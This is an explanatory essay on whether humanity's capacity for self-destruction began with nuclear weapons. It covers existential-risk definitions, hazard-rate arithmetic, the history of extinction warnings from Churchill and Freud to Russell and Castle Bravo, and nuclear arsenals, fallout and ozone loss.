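# Is humanity's power to destroy itself new, and how can we judge when new extinction risks arise?

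## What does it mean for humanity to be able to destroy itself?

Human extinction is the death of every human being. *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, and for almost all of that time only natural events, such as a very large asteroid impact or a supervolcano eruption, could have ended it. Many scientists and philosophers hold that humanity became able to destroy itself in the twentieth century, when it invented nuclear weapons. The usual date for this change is 16 July 1945, when the United States exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert.

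The best-known recent statement of this view is in *The Precipice*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2020). Ord writes that with this detonation humanity's technological power "finally reached the threshold where we might be able to destroy ourselves", and that the threat from within then exceeded the threats from the natural world for the first time. He ranks the change with the Agricultural, Scientific and Industrial Revolutions, and calls the period it opened the Precipice. He thinks this period will last a few centuries at most, because humanity will either bring the risk down or fail to survive it.

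Ord's statement, which may be called the recency claim, combines three claims:

- The capacity is new: human beings once had no means of destroying themselves, and now they have.
- Anthropogenic risk, which human activity creates, is now higher than natural risk, which would exist without human technology.
- The risk is high in absolute terms.

Any of these could be true while another is false. The risk depends not only on having the means of destruction but also on the chance that someone uses them or loses control of them. Ord puts the chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 would have escalated to nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union at 10 to 50 per cent. He warns against reading this as the chance that humanity would have ended, since many people might have survived such a war. If the war had a 1 in 100 chance of ending humanity, the crisis carried a risk of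 between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 200. The risk can also change while the means stay much the same. Ord later told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that nuclear war had felt like a distant memory in 2019 and had since become a more realistic possibility. The United States and Russia already had thousands of warheads in 2019.

Comparing human-caused risk with natural risk sets a fairly low bar. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *The Precipice* (2020), Ord argued that humanity could hardly have survived 2,000 centuries unless natural risk was below about 1 in 1,000 per century. A human-caused risk of 1 in 500 per century would therefore be at least twice the natural risk. Yet a species that faced only that risk could expect to last about 50,000 years, and few people would describe it as close to extinction.

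Ord thinks the true level is much higher. His best guess is about 1 in 100 for the twentieth century and 1 in 6 for this one, though he says such figures cannot be precise. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, calls high estimates like these "pessimism". He argues that, across a range of models, assuming pessimism tends to weaken the case for working to reduce the risk, because a humanity that faces great danger in every century has less of a future to save.

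### Extinction, collapse and existential catastrophe

When Ord writes of humanity destroying itself, he means more than extinction. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk as the risk of such a catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had introduced the term "existential risk" some years earlier. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) describes the bad outcome as one that "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

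The two definitions differ in some edge cases. If humans died out and another intelligent species later evolved on Earth, intelligent life would have continued in Bostrom's sense, but Ord told the Future of Life Institute that he would not count this as humanity's survival. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses whether to define the loss in terms of potential or of the future's expected value. On all the usual definitions, though, a collapse from which humanity never recovers is an existential catastrophe even if some people survive.

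Civilisational collapse is the breakdown of large-scale society, including its states, cities and long-distance trade. It may be local or global, and people may later rebuild. Even mass death does not always cause it. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans, and perhaps one in ten people worldwide, but European civilisation did not collapse.

A nuclear war could cause a global collapse without extinction. If the United States and Russia fired most of their warheads at each other's cities, the fires would send smoke above the clouds, where rain could not wash it out. Enough smoke would block sunlight for years, and harvests would fail in countries that had taken no part in the war, an effect scientists call nuclear winter. Even if 99 of every 100 people died, most of them from hunger, and governments, trade and electricity supply failed everywhere, more than 80 million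 people would still be alive. By Ord's figures, the entire human population at the height of the forager era was only about 6 million.

This would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors or their descendants rebuilt, even after a thousand years. Ord described a worse case in an interview with Andy Fitch for the Los Angeles Review of Books, in which the disaster damages the environment so badly that people remain foragers forever. Extinction could also come slowly. Bostrom points out that humans in stone-age conditions may or may not be hardier than other animals, so the last of them could die long after the war that brought them to that state.

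Ord guesses that humanity would survive a full-scale nuclear war, though he thinks it unclear. Bostrom does not count a smaller nuclear war between India and Pakistan as an existential risk, and Ord sees little threat to humanity's long-term potential from North Korea, which has less than 1 per cent as many warheads as the United States or Russia.

Ord's estimate of 1 in 100 for the twentieth century covers both extinction and unrecoverable collapse, while his estimate of 1 in 6 for this century covers every kind of existential catastrophe, including a permanent dystopia. If these estimates are right, the chance that everyone dies cannot be higher than these figures and may be much lower.

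### Three senses of capacity

When humanity became able to destroy itself depends on what "able" means. It could mean that a technology capable of causing extinction is possible with known science, that someone has already built it, or that people recognise it as dangerous. For nuclear weapons, these senses give dates decades apart.

If humanity can destroy itself once it knows the necessary science, it gained that power before 1945. German chemists discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in December 1938, and within months physicists in several countries saw that it might yield a bomb. To build one, governments still needed money, uranium and a great deal of engineering, but no further discovery about nature. Someone who thinks that only the far more powerful hydrogen bomb could threaten everyone would instead choose a date around 1951, when American physicists found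 a workable design for one.

If the weapons must already exist, July 1945 is too early. Ord notes that a single bomb did the damage of thousands of ordinary ones at Hiroshima, but the United States had only a handful of atomic bombs that summer, and the world had more than two billion people. Bostrom writes that a much greater existential risk emerged later, with the build-up of the American and Soviet arsenals. By this standard, humanity crossed the threshold sometime during the Cold War. It may not have crossed it at all if even those arsenals would have left survivors who could carry on.

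The fear that humanity could destroy itself came before any physical capacity to do so. Before the first atomic bomb test, there was some concern that the explosion would "ignite" the atmosphere in a runaway chain reaction. Bostrom therefore calls the test the first man-made existential risk, although physicists now know that the reaction was impossible. He argues that people must act on what they know at the time, so a danger they cannot rule out is a risk for them even if it later proves unreal.

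Ord writes that early concern about the global effects of nuclear war centred on radioactive fallout and damage to the ozone layer, and that attention moved to smoke only in the 1980s. If the nuclear winter hypothesis is right, the two superpowers had by then been able to cause a worldwide famine for many years without understanding how it would happen.

Biology offers a case in which people recognized a possible means of destruction without having built it. Bostrom describes how Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for pest control accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed all the unvaccinated mice and half of the vaccinated ones. The virus does not affect humans, but it gave scientists reason to suspect that a similar change would make smallpox deadlier, and the researchers had published their work openly. The work did not itself create the capacity to kill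 everyone.

July 1945 thus fits the recency claim only loosely. The first atomic bomb was shown to work that month, but humanity did not have the physical means to destroy itself until at least several years later. Ord's wording, that we "might be able" to destroy ourselves, leaves room for dating the power from that demonstration, and the arsenals did follow. Bostrom's subjective sense of risk also gives a date of 1945, but because of a danger that was never real.

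### Risk per year and risk per century

Some estimates of these dangers are per year and others are per century. The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in a given year, if it has not happened already. If the hazard rate is 1 per cent, the chance of getting through one year is 0.99, and the chance of getting through a hundred in a row is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. The risk per century is therefore about 63 per cent. Adding the yearly risks would give 100 per cent, which is too high because humanity might be lucky every year. For a yearly risk *p*, the risk per century is 1 − (1 − *p*)^100. When *p* is small, addition comes close. A yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 gives 9.5 per cent per century, compared with 10 per cent by addition.

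The same arithmetic works in reverse. The table shows three of Ord's figures as yearly risks, each with the chance of surviving for a thousand years if that risk never changed.

| Risk per century | Equivalent risk per year | Chance of surviving 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (upper limit for natural risk) | about 1 in 100,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 (guess for the twentieth century) | about 1 in 10,000 | 90% |
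| 1 in 6 (guess for the present century) | about 1 in 550 | 16% |

The bottom row shows why Ord calls the present level of risk unsustainable. If natural risk was at most about 1 in 100,000 per year, as the top row shows, then anyone in July 1945 who thought the first atomic test had a higher chance than that of igniting the atmosphere was accepting more risk from one explosion than nature posed in a year.

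Real hazard rates change over time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, an economic study of technology and survival, write the hazard rate at time *t* as δ(*t*). The chance of surviving until *t* is then

S(*t*) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ δ(*s*) d*s*).

The integral is the area under a graph of the hazard rate, and the authors call the total area cumulative risk. Humanity has some chance of avoiding catastrophe forever only if that area is finite. If the hazard rate always stays above some fixed level, however small, catastrophe is certain eventually. But if the risk were 1 in 6 this century and halved every century after that, the chance of avoiding catastrophe forever would be about 70 per cent. If the risk is high now, humanity can have a very long future only if the danger passes, as the astronomer Carl Sagan hoped when he wrote of a "time of perils".

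### State risks and transition risks

The shape of the hazard curve matters as well as its height. Ord distinguishes state risks, which last as long as some condition lasts, from transition risks, which arise from a change to a new condition. A state risk appears on the curve as a plateau, and the area beneath it grows every year, while a transition risk appears as a spike. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, traces the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which uses the term "step risks" for transition risks. The entry gives asteroids as an example of a state risk. Unless people learn to deflect them, the chance that one of a given size hits the Earth by 2030 is higher than the chance that one hits by 2029.

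Nuclear weapons have involved both kinds of risk. The fear that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere concerned a transition risk, because the danger lay in a single event and passed once the bomb had exploded without igniting the air. The arsenals created a state risk. The United States and Russia keep many missiles ready to launch within about ten minutes, so each year brings new chances of an accident or of a false alarm that someone believes.

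The two kinds of risk also call for different responses. A state risk gives us reason to leave the dangerous condition soon. With a transition risk, according to the EA Forum entry, there is no general presumption for either haste or delay, because the total danger does not usually depend on how long the change takes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this by making state risk depend on the level of technology and transition risk on the speed of its development. If technology stopped forever at a level that carries some state risk, catastrophe would eventually be certain. Faster progress could help by shortening the time spent at dangerous levels, but only if safer levels lie ahead.

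They discuss transition risk using a "Russian roulette" model by the economist Charles Jones, in which each new technology is an experiment with a fixed chance of disaster. In this model, speeding up technological development only brings the experiments forward, while stopping it avoids those that remain.

The EA Forum entry also argues that most existential risk today probably comes from transitions, because natural risks are typically state risks, transition risks tend to be anthropogenic, and anthropogenic risk is much the larger share. This inference is loose, since nuclear arsenals are human creations but pose a state risk. It is stronger for artificial intelligence, which the entry names as perhaps the clearest case of a transition risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) supports this by arguing that the total risk would probably stop growing after the first superintelligent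 system appears, because either a catastrophe will have occurred or the system could prevent later ones.

The distinction also limits what we can learn from having survived so far. Every year since 1945 without a nuclear war is some evidence about the state risk from the arsenals, because a war could have started in any of those years. Years without a catastrophe before a transition begins are much weaker evidence about how dangerous the transition will be.

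## When did people start to say that humanity could destroy itself?

By the 1920s, people were writing that humanity could exterminate itself, though the power to do so is usually dated to 1945. The philosopher and historian Émile Torres argues that hardly anyone thought nuclear weapons could do this until 1954. This history matters when judging how far to trust such claims, because some people made them confidently about weapons that could not have exterminated humanity.

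### Extinction by nature came first

People had to believe that humanity could die out before they could fear that it would destroy itself. Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas who wrote *X-Risk: How Humanity Discovered Its Own Extinction*, thinks this belief is only a few centuries old. In an interview with the newsletter Anti-Apocalyptus, he divided its history into four phases. Until the 1600s, he said, people could not conceive of a world without minds. From then until the 1800s, educated people accepted that whole planets could perish, but they assumed that humans also lived elsewhere or would appear again. Between the 1800s and 1950, they came to see that most of the universe might be lifeless and that nothing might ever replace humanity. Since 1950, in his account, people have increasingly grasped how much good humanity could do beyond the Earth if it survives.

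Stories about the end of the world are much older than the idea of human extinction. Moynihan calls them "false friends" of that idea, a term for words that look alike in two languages but differ in meaning. In a religious apocalypse, there is a final judgement and the moral order prevails, while extinction has no such purpose. Beard and Bronson (2023), in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, similarly observe that in religious accounts of the end, humanity continues in some form, whether on Earth, in an afterlife or through rebirth. They trace the newer idea partly to the discovery of fossils, which showed that other species had vanished for good.

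The first dangers people had in mind were natural. By the 1770s, according to Moynihan, some people were calculating the odds that a comet would hit the Earth. In Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826), a plague causes most of the deaths. Lord Byron, quoted in Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, saw technology as a defence against extinction and imagined people using steam power to hurl mountains at an approaching comet.

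### Four warnings before 1945

Forty years later, the American Henry Adams saw technology as the danger. He was in London in 1862 when he heard about the battle of Hampton Roads, where the Confederate ironclad *Merrimac* had proved that wooden warships were obsolete. American Heritage's *Henry Adams' Prophecy* (2024) prints part of the letter he wrote to his brother Charles. Adams expected science to master man "before many centuries more", and thought the human race might some day "commit suicide by blowing up the world".

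The ironclads prompted this thought, but they were no threat to people far from the sea, and Adams did not suggest that they were. He did not name a weapon that could destroy humanity. In the same passage, he expected people to travel in space and perhaps to change the Earth's rotation so that every region would get its share of heat and light. His forecast had a very loose date, and nothing that has happened since refutes it.

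In *The World Set Free*, the English novelist H. G. Wells (1914) described a war in the 1950s in which both sides drop "atomic bombs" on cities. He dedicated the novel to a book about radium by the chemist Frederick Soddy. Scientists knew by then that radioactive atoms hold an enormous store of energy, but they did not know how to release it quickly. Wells's bombs use an invented element, Carolinum, which gives out half its remaining energy every seventeen days. Once dropped, they melt their way into the ground and erupt like small volcanoes for weeks, months or years.

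Such a weapon could ruin a city for a long time, but people elsewhere could keep away from the crater. In the novel, humanity survives because the war shocks the world's rulers into giving up separate sovereign states. Beard and Bronson call the book arguably the first discussion of the existential risk from atomic weapons. That description fits the preface Wells added in 1921 better than the story. He wrote there that keeping the old system of states would bring repeated disasters and might "destroy our race altogether".

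Ten years after the novel, Winston Churchill, then a British politician between ministerial posts, claimed that mankind now had "the tools by which it can unfailingly accomplish its own extermination". His essay, *Shall we all commit suicide?* (Churchill, 1924), appeared in *Nash's Pall Mall Magazine*. Freeman (2010), in *Churchill Asks the Perennial Question*, calls it the first product of Churchill's friendship with the Oxford physicist Frederick Lindemann. Officials of the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, reprinted the essay as a pamphlet in the United States, where more than 250,000 copies were distributed within two weeks. Churchill included it in a 1932 book, which Distributed Proofreaders Canada (2023) has put online.

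His evidence was much weaker than that claim. He started from the campaign the Allies had planned for 1919 in case the First World War went on, with thousands of aeroplanes and a poison gas against which the Germans could not have obtained masks in time. Most of the other weapons he described were only possibilities, and he raised several as questions, such as whether a bomb no bigger than an orange might have the force of a thousand tons of cordite, the standard British propellant, and destroy a town, and whether aircraft without pilots could carry explosives to a city in an endless stream. He was surer that laboratories in several countries were studying disease as a weapon, and he mentioned blight for crops, anthrax for horses and cattle, and plague for armies and whole districts.

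None of this could have killed everyone in 1924. Bombers and gas threatened cities and battlefields, while most of the world's people lived in villages far from either. Anthrax rarely spreads between people, and although plague does, most people survived even the Black Death. Churchill seems to have expected something short of extinction. Later in the essay he wrote that a war between equals might cause "an immeasurable diminution of the human race", and that a one-sided war would end with the losers enslaved.

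Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, made as strong a claim as Churchill. In *Civilization and Its Discontents*, Freud (1930) wrote that people had gained such control over nature that they would have "no difficulty in exterminating one another to the last man". He named no weapon and gave no argument for it. He made the claim at the end of the book, where he asked whether culture could master the human instinct for aggression, to explain why he thought the question had become urgent. The claim was false in 1930, because the world's roughly two billion people were spread over every continent but Antarctica and no army could reach them all.

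### What people feared in 1945

The atomic bomb did not immediately lead most people to repeat these claims. On 25 April 1945, nearly twelve weeks before the first test, US Secretary of War Henry Stimson gave President Harry Truman a memorandum about the bomb, warning that "modern civilization might be completely destroyed" (quoted in Mian and Pelopidas 2022, *Producing Collapse*). Truman wondered in his diary whether the bomb was the destruction by fire that ancient prophets had foretold. Stimson feared collapse and Truman was thinking of an apocalypse in Moynihan's sense, but neither wrote about the extinction of the species.

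Torres (2023) writes in *A Fireball in the Marshall Islands*, an essay on the history of the idea, that the same fear was widespread after Hiroshima. Commentators used apocalyptic language, but Torres finds that almost none of them meant that everyone would die. They thought of the new bombs as far more powerful weapons that the United States and the Soviet Union could use against each other. In 1946 an army lieutenant told an Ohio newspaper that he did not know what the next war would be like, but that soldiers would fight the one after it with spears, which assumes that some people would survive.

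Other documents from the time support Torres. *Horror With Some Hope* (1945), a New Zealand Listener editorial of 17 August, expressed fear of the death of "the majority" and the destruction of everyone's way of life. Hansard (1945) records that in October a member of the House of Lords quoted a statement calling the bomb "a deadly challenger to civilization itself".

Torres relies mainly on the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, because he wrote about the subject in both 1945 and 1954. Russell was writing his article *The Atomic Bomb* (1945) three days after Hiroshima, and he learned of the bombing of Nagasaki while working on it. Although he told readers that "either we shall all perish" or we must acquire a little common sense, he expected some people to survive a war with atomic bombs on both sides. He thought it would wipe out the large cities, the laboratories and the centres of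 government, and leave small farming communities living much as people had in the Dark Ages, presumably without the means to make more bombs. In a letter of 2 September, Russell (1945) predicted an atomic war between the United States and the Soviet Union after which "very little will be left". Read beside the article, this probably means very little of civilisation.

### Castle Bravo

The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in late 1952. Atomic bombs get their energy by splitting heavy atoms, while hydrogen bombs also fuse light ones and can be about a thousand times as powerful. On 1 March 1954 American scientists exploded another hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test code-named Castle Bravo. They expected a yield of about 6 megatons, the energy of 6 million tons of TNT, but the actual yield was about 15 megatons.

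The fireball was more than three miles wide and threw some ten million tons of powdered coral into the air, along with radioactive material from the bomb. The coral came down as white flakes over roughly 7,000 square miles of ocean. Some fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, which was outside the area American experts had thought dangerous. By evening the crew had headaches, nausea and vomiting, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, later died. Scientists detected traces of the fallout in Japan, Australia, India, the United States and parts of Europe.

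Torres thinks fallout changed people's minds more than the size of the explosion did. Someone who lived far from any likely target had little to fear from blast and heat. But radioactive dust travels on the wind, and if the dust from one test could reach several continents, a war with many such bombs might leave nowhere safe to live. This reasoning had a gap, because a detectable trace of fallout is far smaller than a lethal dose. An American civil defence publication of 1955, which Torres quotes, put the reach of deadly fallout at nearly 200 miles. Anyone who concluded that a war would kill everyone also had to assume that enough bombs would explode in enough places to spread a lethal dose worldwide.

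Russell made that assumption, though he presented it as the view of the best authorities. In July 1954 he told the BBC that he was "deeply troubled" about the prospects for mankind, and offered it the last chapter of his new book, which warned of the extermination of the species (Russell 1954). The BBC proposed a "three generations" programme instead, but dropped the idea after Russell replied that it would have no trouble finding some other old man, according to McMaster University's *Man's Peril, 1954–55* (2019). He gave the talk alone on 23 December, to an audience of six or seven million. He said a war with hydrogen bombs was "quite likely to put an end to the human race", with a fortunate minority dying at once and the rest dying slowly from radiation. In 1945 he had imagined that people in farming villages would survive, but he now thought the fallout would probably kill them too.

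The talk led to the Russell–Einstein Manifesto of 1955, which Albert Einstein agreed to sign a few days before he died. Where Russell had said "quite likely" in the broadcast, the manifesto has "might possibly", in the passage that Beard and Bronson quote. That is a much weaker claim, because experts can agree that something is possible while disagreeing about whether the chance is 1 per cent or 90. In the broadcast, as Torres quotes it, Russell also spoke of a bomb 25,000 times as powerful as the one at Hiroshima. *A statement on nuclear weapons*, Festival de Poesía de Medellín's reprint of the manifesto, gives the figure as 2,500. The largest bomb ever exploded was about 3,300 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

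Philosophers soon took up the subject. In 1956 Günther Anders, a German Jewish philosopher, divided history into three periods. In the first all human beings were mortal, in the second all were "killable", and in the third humankind as a whole was killable. He thought the Holocaust had opened the second period and hydrogen bombs the third. The German philosopher Karl Jaspers wrote in 1958 that either "all mankind will physically perish" or its moral and political condition would have to change. Russell had offered the same choice in 1945, but the word "physically" makes it clear that Jaspers meant the death of everyone. In 1959 the theatre critic Kenneth Tynan suggested the name "omnicide" for the new crime of murdering everyone.

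Some officials shared the fear. In March 1958 General Robert Cutler, the president's assistant for national security, wrote to Eisenhower about a war game in which the two sides used 7,000 megatons of nuclear explosives. Cutler called the effects incalculable and thought it possible "that life on the planet may be extinguished". Mian and Pelopidas note that the American arsenal nearly tripled over the next two years.

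### Was 1954 really the first time?

Torres claims that references to human extinction were very rare before Castle Bravo in 1954 and very common soon afterwards. The documents from 1945 support this, although Torres's essay gives no counts. Torres's other claim, that people first regarded self-annihilation as a real possibility in 1954, is overstated.

Churchill and Freud had both said that humanity could exterminate itself, and Churchill's pamphlet ran to a quarter of a million copies. Moynihan told Anti-Apocalyptus that after the First World War many intellectuals and politicians worried that the species might one day wipe itself out through engineered disease or mechanised war. He added that the danger still seemed remote because no technology could bring it about. That describes the general mood better than Churchill's view, since he wrote that humanity already had the tools.

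Mian and Pelopidas also quote several warnings from between 1945 and 1954. In March 1946 the American writer Lewis Mumford accused those in charge of nuclear weapons of acts that would eventually lead to "the destruction of mankind". The physicist I. I. Rabi, who watched the first atomic test, recalled getting gooseflesh a few minutes later at the thought of a threat to all forms of life, though later fears may have influenced his memory. In 1949 a committee of scientists advised the US government against building a hydrogen bomb. The majority called it a weapon of genocide, and a minority statement by Rabi and Enrico Fermi called its existence "a danger to humanity as a whole". The committee's report was secret, so it could not have influenced public opinion.

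The evidence hardest to reconcile with Torres's account comes from Russell himself. In December 1947 he told the Royal Empire Society in London that another world war in which either side had the atomic bomb would probably end all human, animal and vegetable life, according to NZPA's news-agency report *Single World Authority Only Possible Means of Preventing Atomic War*. Seven years later, The Spectator's *Television and Radio* (1954) summed up his famous broadcast in almost the same words. If the agency's report is accurate, Russell had reached this conclusion, or at least was willing to state it in public, more than six years before Castle Bravo.

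Russell may have had a future weapon in mind. The physicist Joseph Rotblat recalled, in a tribute published by Humanists UK, that Russell forecast the hydrogen bomb in the House of Lords in November 1945. He may also have been exaggerating for effect. He was arguing that only a world government could prevent an atomic war, and that willing nations should force the others to accept such a government, by war if necessary. The agency's report doesn't explain how the bombs would kill everyone. In a film previewed to the press in London the same day, Einstein predicted only that civilisation would end within days of a general atomic war.

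Before the Castle Bravo test in March 1954, the few people who warned of human extinction rarely explained how it would happen. After the test, they could point to fallout, which instruments had measured on several continents, and well-known scientists were willing to put their names to the warning.

Moynihan's history does not help much in choosing between 1945 and 1954. In the interview he said that extinction became a policy issue with the bomb, but he also placed the development of the hydrogen bomb in the Second World War, combining the two stages that Torres separates. This hardly matters for his purposes, since most of his phases last for centuries. Even Anders, who tied the power to kill all of humankind to hydrogen bombs, counted his new era from Hiroshima and called 1958 the "Year 13 of the Calamity".

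### False alarms, or a trend that people saw early?

Torres thinks that Russell and Einstein were right to worry in the 1950s, given the science of their day, but that their fear of extinction was overblown, since recent studies suggest that even an all-out nuclear war would leave survivors. On this view, the episode is a reason to doubt later warnings of the same kind. Churchill in 1924 and Freud in 1930 had also said that humanity could exterminate itself, and on Torres's reading they were wrong too, which strengthens the case for doubt.

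These warnings were of different kinds, though. Adams predicted something for a distant future, and Wells told a story in which humanity survives. Churchill and Freud made claims about the present, and those claims were false. Russell claimed in 1954 that if many hydrogen bombs exploded, everyone would probably die. No such war has taken place, so humanity's survival does not show that he was wrong. Only calculations of what the bombs would do can show that. We also cannot work out a rate of false alarms from these texts, because there are only a handful, most are by famous people, and historians found them by looking for alarms.

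Even if false alarms are common, a later danger is still as likely as the other evidence makes it, though a warning on its own is weaker evidence. A warning is evidence of danger only to the extent that people are more likely to give it when the danger is real than when it is not. The ratio of these two probabilities is the Bayes factor. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new weapon could kill everyone, and then hears a famous person say that it could. If famous people would say so 90 per cent of the time when it was true and 10 per cent of the time when it was false, the Bayes factor is 9 and the estimate should rise to 50 per cent. If they would say so 60 per cent of the time even when it was false, the factor is only 1.5 and the estimate should rise to about 14 per cent. The examples of Churchill and Freud suggest that the second case is closer to the truth, but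 the estimate does not fall below 10 per cent in either case.

The writers' politics are another reason to discount claims they made without argument. Churchill ended his essay with an appeal to support the League of Nations, and Wells and Russell both wanted a world government. Presenting the danger in its most frightening form helped each of them make his case. They could still have been right, but the argument they gave for the danger matters more than their confidence in it.

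The more generous reading is that the early writers saw a real trend but misjudged its timing. In his novel, Wells described how the energy that people could command kept growing, and with it their power to destroy, while their ability to escape did not. Churchill's essay correctly anticipated single bombs that could destroy a town, aircraft without pilots and biological weapons programmes. He even underestimated how powerful bombs would become. He imagined an orange-sized bomb with the force of a thousand tons of cordite, or roughly a kiloton. Thirty years later, the Castle Bravo bomb released about 15,000 times as much energy, though it was much larger than the bomb he imagined.

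Churchill underestimated future weapons but overestimated what the weapons of his own time could do to humanity. He saw that explosives were becoming more powerful but never asked how much power it would take to kill everyone. A country can become able to destroy twice as many cities without getting any closer to killing everyone, because, as Torres points out, people also live in Siberia, in the Amazon rainforest and on islands in the middle of the Pacific.

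The generous reading also has a weakness, since it can excuse any failed warning. Whoever gave the warning can always say that only the date was wrong. To be worth testing, a claim about a trend has to state what is increasing and how much of it would be enough to destroy humanity. Churchill and Freud gave their readers nothing like this to check, but the people who warned about fallout did, because a physicist can estimate how many bombs would give a lethal dose to everyone in every inhabited place.

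## When, if ever, did nuclear weapons become able to kill everyone?

Nuclear weapons have probably never been able to kill everyone, even in 1986, when the world had about 70,000 of them. Since sometime in the 1950s, a full-scale nuclear war could have killed hundreds of millions of people directly. It could kill billions more by famine if smoke from burning cities ruined harvests around the world, but scientists disagree about how much smoke would rise high enough to do that.

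To cause extinction, a war would also have to kill people in countries that took no part in it, including people on remote islands that nobody would attack. The power of the bombs therefore matters less than how radioactive dust, ultraviolet light and cold could affect people far away.

### How the arsenals grew

The largest conventional bomb of the Second World War, the British Grand Slam, exploded with the force of about 6.5 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb had a force of about 15,000 tons, or 15 kilotons. The first full-scale hydrogen bomb test, which the United States carried out in the Pacific on 1 November 1952, released 10.4 megatons, about 700 times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. The largest bomb ever tested, the Soviet Union's Tsar Bomba, released about 50 megatons on 30 October 1961. According to Global Issues' *A High-Level Panel of Scientists to Review Deadly Threats from Nuclear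 Weapons* (2025), a 1991 United Nations report compared the energy of one large nuclear weapon with that of all the conventional weapons used in all past wars.

The area a bomb flattens grows more slowly than its explosive yield, roughly as the two-thirds power, because the blast spreads upwards as well as outwards. The Tsar Bomba had about 3,300 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, but it would have flattened only about 220 times the area. Several smaller bombs do more damage than one giant bomb with the same total yield, and both superpowers came to rely on large numbers of smaller warheads.

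| Year | Warheads in the world |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 6 |
| 1952 | 1,055 |
| 1956 | 5,059 |
| 1962 | 30,914 |
| 1986 (peak) | about 70,300 |
| 2026 | about 12,187 |

The totals up to 1962 come from CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table on the website of an Indian disarmament coalition. The last two are from *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a running count kept by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025). According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the American arsenal was largest in 1966, at 31,700 warheads, and the Soviet arsenal in 1986, at more than 40,700. Kristensen and Norris (2013) estimate in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* that countries had built about 125,000 warheads by 2013.

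The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they had already retired. The number available for use has risen from a low of 9,272 in 2017 to 9,745, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). The combined yield of these available warheads equals that of more than 135,000 Hiroshima bombs.

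Today's usable warheads are not enough to destroy the world several times over. The fire at Hiroshima burned about 13 square kilometres. If today's usable warheads burned as much land as 135,000 Hiroshima bombs, they would burn about 1.8 million square kilometres, just over 1 per cent of the Earth's land. By the same calculation, the six bombs of 1945 would burn 78 square kilometres, an area smaller than Manhattan and the Bronx together. Attackers would aim at densely populated places, so the share of people killed would be much larger than the share of land burned. Even so, in one modelled war with 4,400 warheads used on cities, the bombs directly kill 360 million people, about 5 per cent of the world's population in the model.

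### Fallout

The first danger to people outside the target areas would be fallout. When a bomb explodes on or near the ground, it draws up soil, which mixes with the radioactive remains of the bomb. The larger particles come down within hours, mostly downwind, and can kill people over a wide area. The finest particles stay up much longer and can travel around the world.

By the time the fine particles land, they have lost most of their radioactivity. As a rule of thumb, the radiation falls tenfold for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion. It drops to about a hundredth of its one-hour level after two days, and about a thousandth after two weeks. The worldwide traces of fallout from Castle Bravo were therefore weak evidence for Russell's fear of extinction. The rapid decay also means that people who stay in a cellar for the first two weeks avoid much of the dose.

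In Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* (1957), the people of Melbourne wait for fallout from a nuclear war in the Northern Hemisphere to reach and kill them. James Scouras of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which does research for the US military, cites the novel in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (2019) as an influential picture of a danger that scientists came to understand as limited in space, time and size. Long-lived radioactive substances would still cause cancers for decades, and a war in 1986 would have spread far more of them than a war now.

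### The ozone layer

In the 1970s, fears of extinction from nuclear war shifted to damage to the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. A nuclear fireball is hot enough to make nitrogen and oxygen in the air combine into nitrogen oxides. If these reach the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, they speed up the destruction of ozone without being used up, so a small amount can do a lot of damage.

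In 1985 the US National Research Council estimated that a 6,500-megaton war would destroy about 17 per cent of the world's ozone within a year, and that half of the loss would remain by the third year. Later researchers found that smoke could do more damage than the fireballs, because it heats the stratosphere and ozone breaks down faster in warm air. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), the most recent official review, cites a 2021 model by Charles Bardeen and colleagues in which a very smoky war destroys up to 75 per cent of the world's ozone. But the smoke also shades the ground, so the extra ultraviolet light arrives mainly as the air clears. In that model, ultraviolet light at the surface rises by 10 to 20 per cent about eight years after the war and stays high for about four years.

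The writer Jonathan Schell imagined in 1982 that the loss of ozone would leave America "a republic of insects and grass". But people can protect themselves from ultraviolet light with clothes and roofs, so the greater danger is to crops and to the plankton that fish depend on. Both would already be short of light and warmth if the war had produced that much smoke.

### From burning cities to famine

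Smoke is the main reason some people still think a nuclear war could end humanity. The argument for nuclear winter has several steps, and it fails if any of them is wrong.

The flash of a nuclear explosion can start fires kilometres away, and the blast starts more by wrecking buildings. If the fires merge, they may become a firestorm, in which hot air rises in a single column, wind rushes in from every side and nearly everything flammable burns. Otherwise the fire moves along a front, and its smoke usually stays lower. Hiroshima had a firestorm, while the fire in Nagasaki covered only about a quarter as much area, perhaps because hills shielded parts of the city from the flash and there was less to burn.

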